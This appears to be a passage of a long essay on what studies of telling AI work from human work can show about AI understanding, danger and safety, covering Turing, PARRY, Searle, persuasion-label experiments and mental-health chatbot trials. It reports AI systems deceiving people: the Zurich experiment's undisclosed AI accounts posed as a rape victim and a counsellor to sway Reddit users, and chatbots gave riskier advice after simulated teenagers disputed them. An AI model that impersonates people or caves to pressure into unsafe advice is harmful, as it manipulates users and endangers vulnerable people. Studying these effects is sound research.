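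People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but types "odd numbers" instead of "primes". The proof then takes one line, because any even number n is 1 + (n − 1), and both terms are odd. The computer will correctly accept the proof, but the theorem is much less interesting than the one the person meant to prove.

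Programmers can use the same method on code. Someone who tried to prove that function B never crashes would get stuck at the empty setting, even if they hadn't thought of it beforehand. They would also get stuck on function A, because both functions crash if a setting contains "abc", which none of the four tests in the table reveals.

### Paid projects

A lot of paid work has no automatic test. A client who commissions an animation, for example, has to look at it and decide whether it is good enough. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) applied the same kind of judgment to AI agents' work on real freelance projects, counting how often it was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

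Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index covers older and newer agents, so it can support a claim that the gap is closing, which the New York Times quiz couldn't.

The index depends on people's judgement, so it is less objective than a checked proof, but it is much closer to what a client wants to know than a detection score would be. Whether an animation looks AI-made doesn't determine whether it is worth paying for or includes everything the client ordered. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the index's professional standard on nearly six projects in ten.

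The evidence that today's AI systems are highly capable comes from measures like these, so detection studies aren't needed to establish it. AI-written code would pass the same tests even if programmers could always recognise it.

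## Inferring that the system understands

René Descartes thought that people could always identify a machine by talking to it, because it could not reply appropriately to whatever they said. Many people now use similar reasoning to conclude that a chatbot must understand what it is saying if nobody can tell it from a person. Alan Turing's 1950 paper is the usual authority for this, but Turing claimed less than people often assume, and he had in mind a judge who could ask questions.

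### What Turing proposed

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game in which an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. On that wording, the machine has to fool the interrogator as often as men do, which might not be 50% of the time. Later in the paper, a man plays against the machine, a setup closer to the one researchers use today.

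Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. People have since used this forecast as a pass mark. In 2014, the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot had passed because it fooled 33% of the judges.

Turing did not claim that a machine must pass in order to think. He called it a very strong objection that a machine might think but fail because it thinks very differently from a person, though he saw no need to worry about this if a machine did pass. He considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and proposed the imitation game as a replacement. He also accepted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but did not think anyone had to solve it before answering whether a machine could pass.

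*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that Turing's imitation game was a thought experiment, and that a machine built specifically to pass would not have qualified. Its best evidence is a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it cheating to arrange a machine's education so that it grew into a form someone had planned. But so strict a rule is hard to reconcile with the 1950 paper, where Turing expected a machine "programmed for playing the game" to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator. In his sample dialogue, the machine takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, and its answer is 100 too low.

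Turing also explained why questioning matters. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know it had written it. Turing replied with an imaginary oral exam on a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing pointed out that teachers use such exams to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

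Most detection studies do not let participants question the maker about the work. Porter and Machery's participants read ChatGPT's poems but could not ask it about any word in them, and Noll's program could not have answered a question about the picture it produced.

### The argument from open-ended questions

The best case for the inference starts from the range of subjects a conversation can cover. In "Can Machines Think?" (1985), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that nothing could win the imitation game without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, about a committee that denied a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. A reader needs to know something about committees, parades and politics to work out who "they" are, because grammar doesn't settle it.

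An interrogator can ask the system about anything, so the questions are unpredictable. A system that could give sensible answers to 80% of the questions people might ask would get through 20 of them without a bad answer only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). A system that does get through can therefore probably answer most of the questions that nobody asked. Understanding would explain that kind of success, and for a long time nobody had another good explanation.

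This inference works only if interrogators ask demanding questions and treat a bad answer as a sign of a machine. If they chat about the weather, or have some reason to excuse nonsense, a system can pass as human with much less understanding.

Gonçalves adds, in the test's favour, that Turing was content to use chess as a first test of machine intelligence. Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi pushed him towards language, which critics thought machines would never master. Deciding that language requires no intelligence once machines have mastered it looks like changing the rules after losing. That complaint is fair, but people can also discover that a task requires less than they had supposed, as they did with some conversations in the early 1970s.

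### PARRY and its random version

*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoia. PARRY searched each message for word patterns that its programmers had classed as hostile, kind or neutral, and adjusted its scores for fear, anger and mistrust. "Does the Mafia know you are here?", for example, counted as a threat and raised the fear score. PARRY then chose a reply from prewritten lists. If it recognised nothing in a message, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the topic or started another.

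Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without knowing that either was a program. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which was the patient. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right. They sent the same pairs to 100 computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who replied (48%) were right. History of Information's *Kenneth Colby Develops PARRY* repeats a garbled version from Wikipedia that gives the psychiatrists' score as 48%.

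Both results have wide intervals, from about 36% to 66% for the psychiatrists and 36% to 60% for the computer scientists. The comparison also included only three human patients, one of whom took part six times, according to *Validation* (1974), a draft book chapter by Colby. Colby and Hilf themselves wrote that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing could question it directly.

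Colby came to think that asking judges to pick out the machine was a poor test. To check this, he made a second program, RANDOM-PARRY, which chose PARRY's sentences at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and Colby sent their transcripts, paired with interviews of patients, to 200 other psychiatrists. Of the 69 who answered, 34 (49%) correctly identified the patient, so RANDOM-PARRY had done as well as PARRY.

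The psychiatrists did notice a difference, though. When Colby asked them to rate the two "patients" on specific symptoms, they rated RANDOM-PARRY as more bizarre, more disordered in its thinking and worse at understanding language than the real patients. In a separate survey, psychiatrists also rated the ordinary PARRY higher than the patients on these three scales, but not as high as RANDOM-PARRY. The judges could see that the program often failed to understand what people said to it, but they couldn't tell that it was a program, presumably because a very ill person might also give answers that don't fit the question. This is strong evidence against inferring understanding from a detection score.

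*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) quotes a 1974 parody by Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA. Weizenbaum announced a program that perfectly simulated an autistic patient by never responding, and added that it would run on an ordinary typewriter "not connected to a computer at all". The parody relies on a crude stereotype of autism, but it correctly shows that a machine can match an unresponsive person by doing nothing.

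The parody is less fair to the rest of Colby's research. He made a strong and a weak version of PARRY, and psychiatrists who didn't know a computer was involved rated the strong one as more paranoid than the patients and the weak one as less so. A disconnected typewriter could not produce that pattern of ratings. The ratings support the claim that PARRY reproduced some features of paranoid speech, which was Colby's aim, but they have little bearing on whether it understood anything.

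A program can pass for a person by playing a role in which bad answers seem natural, a trick Shieber calls "PARRY's finesse". At the first Loebner Prize contest in 1991, each program could choose its own topic, and the winner chose "whimsical conversation". Five of the ten judges took it for a person, although it mostly turned their own words back on them. The rules told judges to stay on the topic and avoid "trickery or guile", which excluded the methods that would have exposed it. Three judges also mistook a woman who knew a lot about Shakespeare for a computer. The chatbot at the Royal Society in 2014 posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused gaps in its knowledge and mistakes in its English.

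### Block's lookup table

PARRY would have failed under serious questioning. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would never fail under such questioning, and argued that it had no intelligence at all.

Block's machine handles conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers first write out every possible conversation of that length in which one side's contributions are sensible. When the judge types a message, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one, and sends the reply that comes next. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three messages, and so on. Every reply is sensible because the programmers judged it so beforehand. The machine only searches a list, so any intelligence in the conversation came from the programmers. If that is right, intelligence can't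 consist of sensible conversation alone, because it also depends on how a system produces its answers.

Nobody could build Block's table. Suppose a judge chooses from only 1,000 possible messages at each turn, far fewer than people have. After ten turns, the table needs 10³⁰ entries. After 27, it needs 10⁸¹, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block knew this and thought it didn't matter, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

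I think both sides are right about different claims.

Block's table refutes the claim that intelligence simply is the ability to converse sensibly. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that sensible conversation is good evidence of intelligence, since no real system could be such a table. Shieber's "The Turing Test as Interactive Proof" (2007) defends the test on similar grounds. A machine small enough to fit in the universe can't store all the answers needed for a long, unpredictable conversation, so if it can handle one, it must be working them out in some more general way.

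That defence doesn't work for a single poem or picture. A machine needs only one stored entry to print a poem, and a table with a good poem on each of 1,000 subjects would fit on a phone. This happened by accident when ChatGPT reproduced the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* for Porter and Machery's study, and that poem was no evidence that ChatGPT understood Chaucer.

Short, predictable chats fall somewhere in between. Many people open with the same few questions, and training data with a huge amount of human conversation may contain good answers to most of them.

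### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle's objection, in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), doesn't depend on a table of stored answers. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story in Chinese, followed by questions about it. Searle knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to pass back in response to which shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker. The argument then runs:

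1. Searle is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese.
2. Searle doesn't understand a word of the story.
3. So running the program isn't enough to produce understanding.

The most common reply to the third step is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules, did all the work in his head and left the room, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

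Defenders of the reply answer that the man's own ignorance doesn't show that nothing in him understands the story. If someone asked him in English what the story was about, he couldn't say, but if they asked in Chinese, they would get a correct answer. He would in effect be running a second set of abilities that he can't use in English. Searle found the idea of a second mind absurd, while his critics thought it seems absurd only because nobody can picture a large enough rulebook. Philosophers still disagree about this.

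If Searle is right, a longer conversation is no better evidence of understanding than a short one, because he grants from the start that the answers are perfect. His argument counts as much against inferring understanding from a conversation as from a poem, a correct proof or a working program, so it gives no special reason to distrust detection studies. Searle regarded the brain as a machine and so accepted that machines could think, but he claimed that running the right program could never be enough to make one think.

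### GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and ELIZA

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported the three-party experiments that appeared in a journal the following year. The win rate is how often interrogators judged the system, rather than the real person, to be the human.

| System | Instructions | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% |
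| LLaMA-3.1-405B | No persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 21% |

ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program that looks for a keyword and rearranges the sentence around it. It can turn any sentence of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X?", whatever X means. The largest set he had tried contained about 50 keywords. Nobody believes that such a program understands more than GPT-4o, which can summarise a contract or explain a joke.

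The likely reason is that interrogators were looking for something else. In an earlier study by the same researchers, some people thought ELIZA was too bad to be a modern AI and must be an uncooperative human. GPT-4o without a persona probably sounded like the helpful assistant interrogators expected an AI to be.

The same problem appears within a single model. GPT-4.5 knew as much about the world with the slang-using persona as without it, but its win rate was 73% with the persona and 36% without. A test of ability should arguably use the conditions in which the system does best, which is a good reason not to treat the 36% as evidence that GPT-4.5 lacks understanding. The higher rate still doesn't measure understanding, because the persona only taught the model how to behave.

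Benjamin Bergen draws a similar conclusion in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. He says the models won partly by making human-like mistakes, which he doesn't think is the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind. Turing's imaginary machine also got a sum wrong, but only to hide how good it was at arithmetic.

Bergen also suggested that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so themselves. In a May 2026 test in Finland for *Cultural Competence in Context*, Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that the human players received and had it write its own instructions for passing as human. They added only a rule to match the length of the human's answers. They had predicted that Finnish judges would identify the model, but the judges did no better than chance.

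With only 36 games, however, the result is imprecise. The model scored 0.03, where guessing scores 0, with a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. The researchers had decided in advance that the model would pass if its score didn't differ significantly from chance, a standard that is easier to meet in a small study.

Judges explained their choice after each question, and these explanations are more informative than the score. When judges relied on language, such as slang or a missing comma, they were wrong more often than right (a score of −0.35). They did better when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes (0.14), or on what they knew about the limits of AI models (0.29, though the evidence for that advantage is weaker). A third of the judgements rested mainly on the style or correctness of a reply's language, which reveals very little about whether its author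 understood the question.

Segersven had earlier run a similar test among rock climbers. The AI model got the slang and the facts right, but it couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers know what to ask each other, and their questions exposed a limit that might not have shown up in a general chat.

Models have also failed such tests for reasons that reveal little about understanding. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI agents chatted in groups and then tried to identify the humans. People picked out the AI agents with high confidence. The agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's. Long messages may reveal that the writer is a machine, but they don't show that it has misunderstood anything. People can fail such tests too. In an earlier imitation game in Finland, second-generation Finnish Somalis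 found it hard to pass as majority Finns, although they had grown up in the country.

### The *Nature* comment and a reply

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 *Nature* comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argues that AI does, partly on the basis of GPT-4.5's 73%. The four come from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, and Johnson reports that the comment grew out of a year of discussions between them. (Leon Bergen and Benjamin Bergen are different people, though both work at UC San Diego.)

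The comment's case would lose little without the Turing test, because the olympiad mathematics and successful scientific hypotheses it also cites don't depend on anybody mistaking a chatbot for a person. But the comment does use Turing's method of judging intelligence by behaviour.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat a person and a language model as two black boxes and compare their outputs. He argues that people built the models and know that they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction". In his view, this mechanism is enough to explain the models' behaviour without adding understanding or intelligence, and there is no such alternative explanation for human behaviour. He accepts that artificial general intelligence is possible, but would want evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

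Weizenbaum had described the same effect in 1966. Once someone explains a program's workings, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer stops calling it intelligent. In a 1948 report that Gonçalves quotes, Turing had already written that one man might consider an object intelligent while another would not, because the second had found out the rules of its behaviour.

The explanation of ELIZA is much more complete than Vannacci's explanation of language models. Someone who knows ELIZA's rules can predict each reply and see that the meaning of the words plays no part. "Token prediction" describes what developers train a model to do, not how a trained model works out that "they" means the protesters, and one way to predict text well might be to represent what it is about. Vannacci's standard also seems impossible to meet, because a complete account of any machine's mechanism would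 explain all its behaviour, just as a complete account of the brain would explain all of a person's.

The same behaviour can be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so a model may sound like someone who understands grief or rock climbing because many such people have written about it. A child who talked the same way would have had far fewer examples to copy.

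### What a claim about understanding would need

Passing a test is evidence of understanding only if a system that understands is more likely to pass than one that doesn't. RANDOM-PARRY passed the transcript test, so passing it revealed nothing about understanding. The three-party test is better. ELIZA won only 23% of its games, so a method as simple as ELIZA's can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%. But researchers have no control system that is as fluent as GPT-4.5 and known to lack understanding, so they can't estimate how often one would pass.

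If a system already proves theorems and writes working programs, a good conversation adds a different kind of evidence that it understands. Conversation can cover everyday subjects that those tasks don't, and it requires the system to keep track of what somebody has said. Judges learn most about the system's understanding by assessing its replies rather than guessing who wrote them. Zhao and colleagues used answers to the Strange Stories test, which asks people to explain why characters say things they don't literally mean. A judge can spot the AI's answer because it is longer, but should grade the answer to find out whether the AI understood the story.

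To test whether a chatbot understands a sonnet it has written, poetry teachers could question the chatbot and several human poets about their own sonnets for as long as they liked. The chatbot would not adopt a persona that could excuse strange replies. The teachers would rate each answer for comprehension before guessing who gave it. They would also question a version of the chatbot that gave its answers in random order, as RANDOM-PARRY did. If that version scored as well as the others, the questions were too easy. If the chatbot matched the poets and the random version did much worse, the chatbot would have shown the abilities that teachers normally accept as understanding a poem. Someone persuaded by Searle would still want to know what was producing the answers.

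## Inferring danger or safety

A chatbot can help a fraudster or give a patient bad advice without understanding anything. When people can't tell its output from a person's, some conclude that it is dangerous because it can deceive, and others conclude that it is safe because it does as well as an expert.

### From not noticing to harm

To harm someone by deception, an AI-generated work has to reach them, lead them to believe something false and get them to act on it. The total harm also depends on how many people the sender can reach.

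Suppose a fraudster phones 100 people in the cloned voice of a relative. If 60 of them believe it and 5% of those send money, there are three victims. If the clone were perfect and everyone believed it, there would be five. If software let the fraudster make 10,000 calls with the original clone, there would be 300. A detection study can help estimate how many people believe the voice, but not how many of them send money or how many calls the fraudster makes.

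Knowing that AI is involved also protects people much more in some cases than in others:

| What someone receives | False belief that does the harm | Would knowing it was AI help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A call from a relative who needs money | The relative is speaking | Almost always |
| A photo of a politician taking a bribe | It happened | Usually |
| A story about surviving a crime | The writer lived through it | Usually, but a person could also invent it |
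| An email asking for a bank password | The bank sent it | Only a little, because banks use AI too |
| An argument for a policy | Possibly none | Very little, in recent experiments |
| A faked sexual image of a real person | None | Not much, because it can humiliate the person anyway |

Impersonation is the clearest case for inferring danger. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup was suspicious of an email from fraudsters, but sent them about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. In 2019, the head of a British energy firm transferred €220,000 after a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The firm's insurer blamed voice-cloning software, though a skilled mimic might have done the same.

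These cases show that every step from deception to loss can happen, but not how often. Even in these cases, the victim mainly needs to know whether the caller is their boss, and they can check by calling back on a known number, however good the clone is. People who can't tell a cloned voice from a real one therefore aren't necessarily defenceless.

With phishing, a detection score is an even weaker guide to harm, because someone who wrongly thinks a person wrote a phishing email can still delete it. Ramos lists a study by Madleňák and colleagues in which 21 security professionals judged phishing-related content and were right 57% of the time.

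### Labels on AI-written arguments

If AI-written arguments persuade people because they don't know where the arguments came from, a label should make the arguments less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly labelled each message as written by an expert AI model or by a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled. Readers rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

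Support rose by 9.7 points on average. The rise was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% interval from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 larger). It differed by only 0.1 points between the AI label and no label, and the interval excludes a reduction of more than 1.7 points, or about 18% of the average effect. Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so readers hadn't simply ignored it.

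Conditions in the experiment favoured the messages, since few people had firm views on the chosen policies and the label described the AI as an expert. Older readers did respond about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations with a chatbot. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 with one, although 97.8% of people who saw the label remembered it. An equivalence test ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. That margin is wide, at nearly 30% of the chatbot's effect, but the 90% interval for the difference was only about 2 points either way.

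An AI label can lower people's opinion of a text without changing the text's effect on them. Some earlier studies seemed to show that labels work. In one, described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged arguments less persuasive when the label said that an AI wrote them. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people and found that an AI label made them think a news article less accurate but did not change their support for the policy it described.

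Labels affect belief more for pictures than for written arguments. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels reduced belief in the claims implied by AI-generated images by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This is probably because people treat a photograph as evidence that something happened, and the label removes much of that evidence. The quality of a written argument, such as one for paying student athletes, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

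Telling people what an AI is trying to do seems to protect them from persuasion more than telling them that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) combined several experiments and found that warnings cut the persuasive effect by 48% (interval 37% to 60%).

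It is less clear how much covert persuasion changes people's politics outside such experiments. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour as well as attitudes. But a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), found little effect even though the persuasion was hidden.

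### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion by posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView without telling its members. On this Reddit forum, people state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that makes them reconsider. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' preliminary summary, reports that the AI commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded posts that later disappeared, which left 478.

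| Who wrote the comments | Comments that earned a delta |
| --- | --- |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI that also had guesses about the poster's age, gender, politics and so on | 18% |
| AI trained on successful comments to match the forum's style | 9% |
| Forum users | 3% |

The researchers report that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This is weaker evidence than a detection test would provide, because nobody asked users what they thought, and a suspicious user could have moved on without saying so. Deccan Herald's *University of Zurich scientists made Reddit users AI test subjects* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer as saying the company had detected many of the accounts.

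The experiment also can't show that hiding the AI made it persuasive, because none of the comments were labeled as AI. The AI trained to match the forum's style should have blended in best, but it earned half as many deltas as the others, so blending in probably doesn't explain their success.

The comparison with users has other problems. The 3% includes hasty comments, whereas each AI comment was chosen as the best of 16 drafts. The researchers partly address this by comparing the AI with individual users, and report that the version with personal information did better than 99% of them. They also lost 55% of the posts, which could bias the results if being persuaded made people more or less likely to delete a post. Finally, a delta shows that someone acknowledged on a forum that they had changed their mind, but not whether the change lasted.

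Concealment may have mattered more when the AI claimed personal experience. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that, according to the moderators, the AI's accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A reader who gave weight to those experiences would have had good reason to stop giving them weight after learning that they were invented.

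When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people without consent. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

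The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Undetected AI can damage that trust even if it persuades nobody. Members who can't tell who is real may stop listening to one another, much as players of Müller and Choong's voice game came to doubt more of the genuine recordings.

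### Therapists' replies and newspaper advice

In mental health, people more often treat it as good news when readers cannot tell AI replies from human ones. Fortune's *In a showdown of psychotherapists vs ChatGPT the latter wins* (2025) reported on an experiment in *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen professionals, most of them psychologists, and ChatGPT wrote replies to 18 short descriptions of couples in therapy. The professionals voted for the best human replies, and members of the research team voted for ChatGPT's best. A panel of 830 Americans then read a human or an AI reply to each description, rated it and guessed who had written it.

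The panel correctly labelled 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's. Overall accuracy was about 54%, with a d′ of 0.18. The panel's ability to tell these replies apart was very small but, given thousands of judgements, clearly not zero. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 69% across descriptions.

Hatch and colleagues predicted that the panel wouldn't be able to tell AI replies from human ones, and that the gap between those two percentages would be close to zero. But the gap measures response bias, so a panel that labelled every reply correctly would also have a gap of zero.

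The panel rated ChatGPT's replies 1.6 points higher on qualities such as empathy, on a scale from 5 to 35. ChatGPT's replies were also nearly twice as long. The raters were not the people in the descriptions, only 18% had ever been in couple therapy, and nobody tried the advice. Hatch and colleagues list the lack of therapeutic context as a limitation and want clinicians to supervise such systems. But they also suggest that someone with the right clinical knowledge would need only some programming experience to create and sell an AI therapist.

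*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) tested clinicians on six reader questions from a Swedish newspaper. The researchers took the experts' published answers, had GPT-4 write an alternative to each, and removed obvious signs of AI, such as bullet points. Forty-three clinicians (Ramos gives 45) judged 104 pairs of answers and labelled 45% of the answers correctly. If each pair counts as one observation, the 95% interval is about 35% to 55%. The researchers had planned for more than 95 participants for this kind of question but stopped early.

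The clinicians also rated each answer's scientific quality from 1 to 5. These ratings are more relevant to safety than their guesses about the author. The AI averaged 3.5 and the experts 3.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. But an average can't show whether any one answer contained harmful advice.

### What a clinical trial can measure

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a clinical trial that randomly assigned 263 adults in Sweden to six groups. One group stayed on a waiting list, and the other five took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy. Four of those five also received written feedback, two from a therapist and two from an AI. In each pair, the researchers told one group that the feedback came from a human and the other that it came from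 an AI. The fifth group worked through the course alone.

Patients who received AI feedback finished 1.15 points worse on a 68-point social anxiety scale than those who received human feedback. The interval ran from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. The researchers could not rule out a disadvantage of 3.3 points, which they had decided beforehand they would need to do to count AI feedback as no worse than human feedback. They had planned for 480 patients, and only about half of those given feedback completed the final questionnaire.

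The trial also detected no benefit from receiving any feedback compared with working alone. If human feedback added little, then matching it would be weak evidence that the AI's feedback worked.

The trial also measured detection and outcomes in the same patients. On a scale from 0 ("certain AI") to 100 ("certain human"), patients rated the therapists' feedback at about 44 and the AI's at about 29, so they could partly tell the two apart. The trial detected no effect on symptoms from either the true source or the stated one, though with groups this small it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, patients' guesses about the source were a poor substitute for measuring their anxiety.

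Trials can also record dangerous replies, which may be rare. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults. Symptoms improved more among its users than among people on a waiting list, though this doesn't show that it worked as well as a therapist. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including ones that gave medical advice.

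Users sent an average of 260 messages. If half of the participants had the chatbot, they sent about 27,000 in total, so staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. At that rate, a sample of 18 replies has less than a 1% chance of including at least one corrected reply. Hatch and colleagues' panel saw 18 ChatGPT replies, and the researchers had picked the best ones. Even if those 18 had been a random sample and all safe, the true rate of unsafe replies could have been as high as 15%.

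Judging single replies also misses problems that develop during a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated users and found that risk typically built up over several turns. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the chatbots had no special instructions for talking to teenagers, failures over diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10–12 percentage points after the teenager disputed an answer, and more than 80% of the chatbots showed this increase. Simulated teenagers may behave differently from real ones, but Hatch's panel and Franke Föyen's clinicians could not dispute the replies they read, so their studies could not have detected this effect.

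Other harms may take longer still. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes clinicians' concern about a minority of users who drift towards delusions or suicidal crisis over days or weeks. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found at least three reported suicides or suicide attempts in which families or clinicians thought a chatbot had played a part. News reports can't establish what the chatbots caused. But people who turn to a chatbot for support generally know that it is an AI and would learn nothing new from a label, so a system can be dangerous even when everybody recognises it as AI.

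### Missing the author and missing the mistake

Suppose a clinician reads an AI-written reply that tells a patient to stop taking a medicine suddenly, which would be dangerous. To protect the patient, the clinician has to spot the bad advice, whether or not they know an AI wrote it. The ability to spot such errors therefore bears directly on whether people can supervise AI work, while the ability to recognize AI writing does not. Supervisors also usually know which work the AI did, so they rarely have to tell it apart from human work, as participants in a detection study do.

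Knowing the author can still help indirectly. The developers in Vanderbilt's study repaired code better when they knew it came from Copilot, perhaps because they checked it differently. But a label can also make people worse at judging content. The Debrief, a science news site, reports a study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation more credible.

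To measure how often people notice mistakes, researchers need to know where the mistakes are. That was simple with the faulty Python functions that beginners read, but it is harder in therapy. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), clinicians looked for the point in a conversation where risk began, and identified the same turn in 61% of the conversations that at least two of them had flagged. The clinicians and an automated safety system agreed almost perfectly on whether there was any risk.

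In Hlynsson and colleagues' trial, a licensed psychologist reviewed every AI message before it went out and changed none of them. The messages may have needed no changes, or the psychologist may have missed some problems. Hlynsson and colleagues report no second, independent review that could show which, so the trial tested supervised AI feedback without measuring how well the supervision worked.

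### What a claim about danger or safety would need

Anyone who claims that undetected AI is dangerous should specify the harm and show that detection would reduce it. For example, a bank could ask customers to consent to simulated scam calls within the next year, some from human actors and some using cloned voices. It would teach one group to listen for signs of cloning, tell another to call back on a known number, and give a third no advice. The bank would count how many people in each group tried to transfer money. If calling back prevented nearly all the attempted transfers, whether customers could recognize a cloned voice would matter much less than whether they called back.

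A clinic that wants to use an AI therapist needs a trial that is large enough to rule out a meaningful disadvantage, follows patients for months, and records every serious incident. To be 95% confident that fewer than one reply in 2,000 is dangerous, independent reviewers would have to check about 6,000 randomly chosen replies, reading each in its full conversation, and find none dangerous.

The clinic would also have to test its reviewers. It could mix conversations with known errors into their ordinary work and calculate their hit rate for errors and false alarm rate for sound advice. If they caught only half of the dangerous replies, they would have to check about 12,000 replies and find none dangerous to give the same confidence as finding none among 6,000 with perfect detection.

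## How detection findings are used in capability and policy debates

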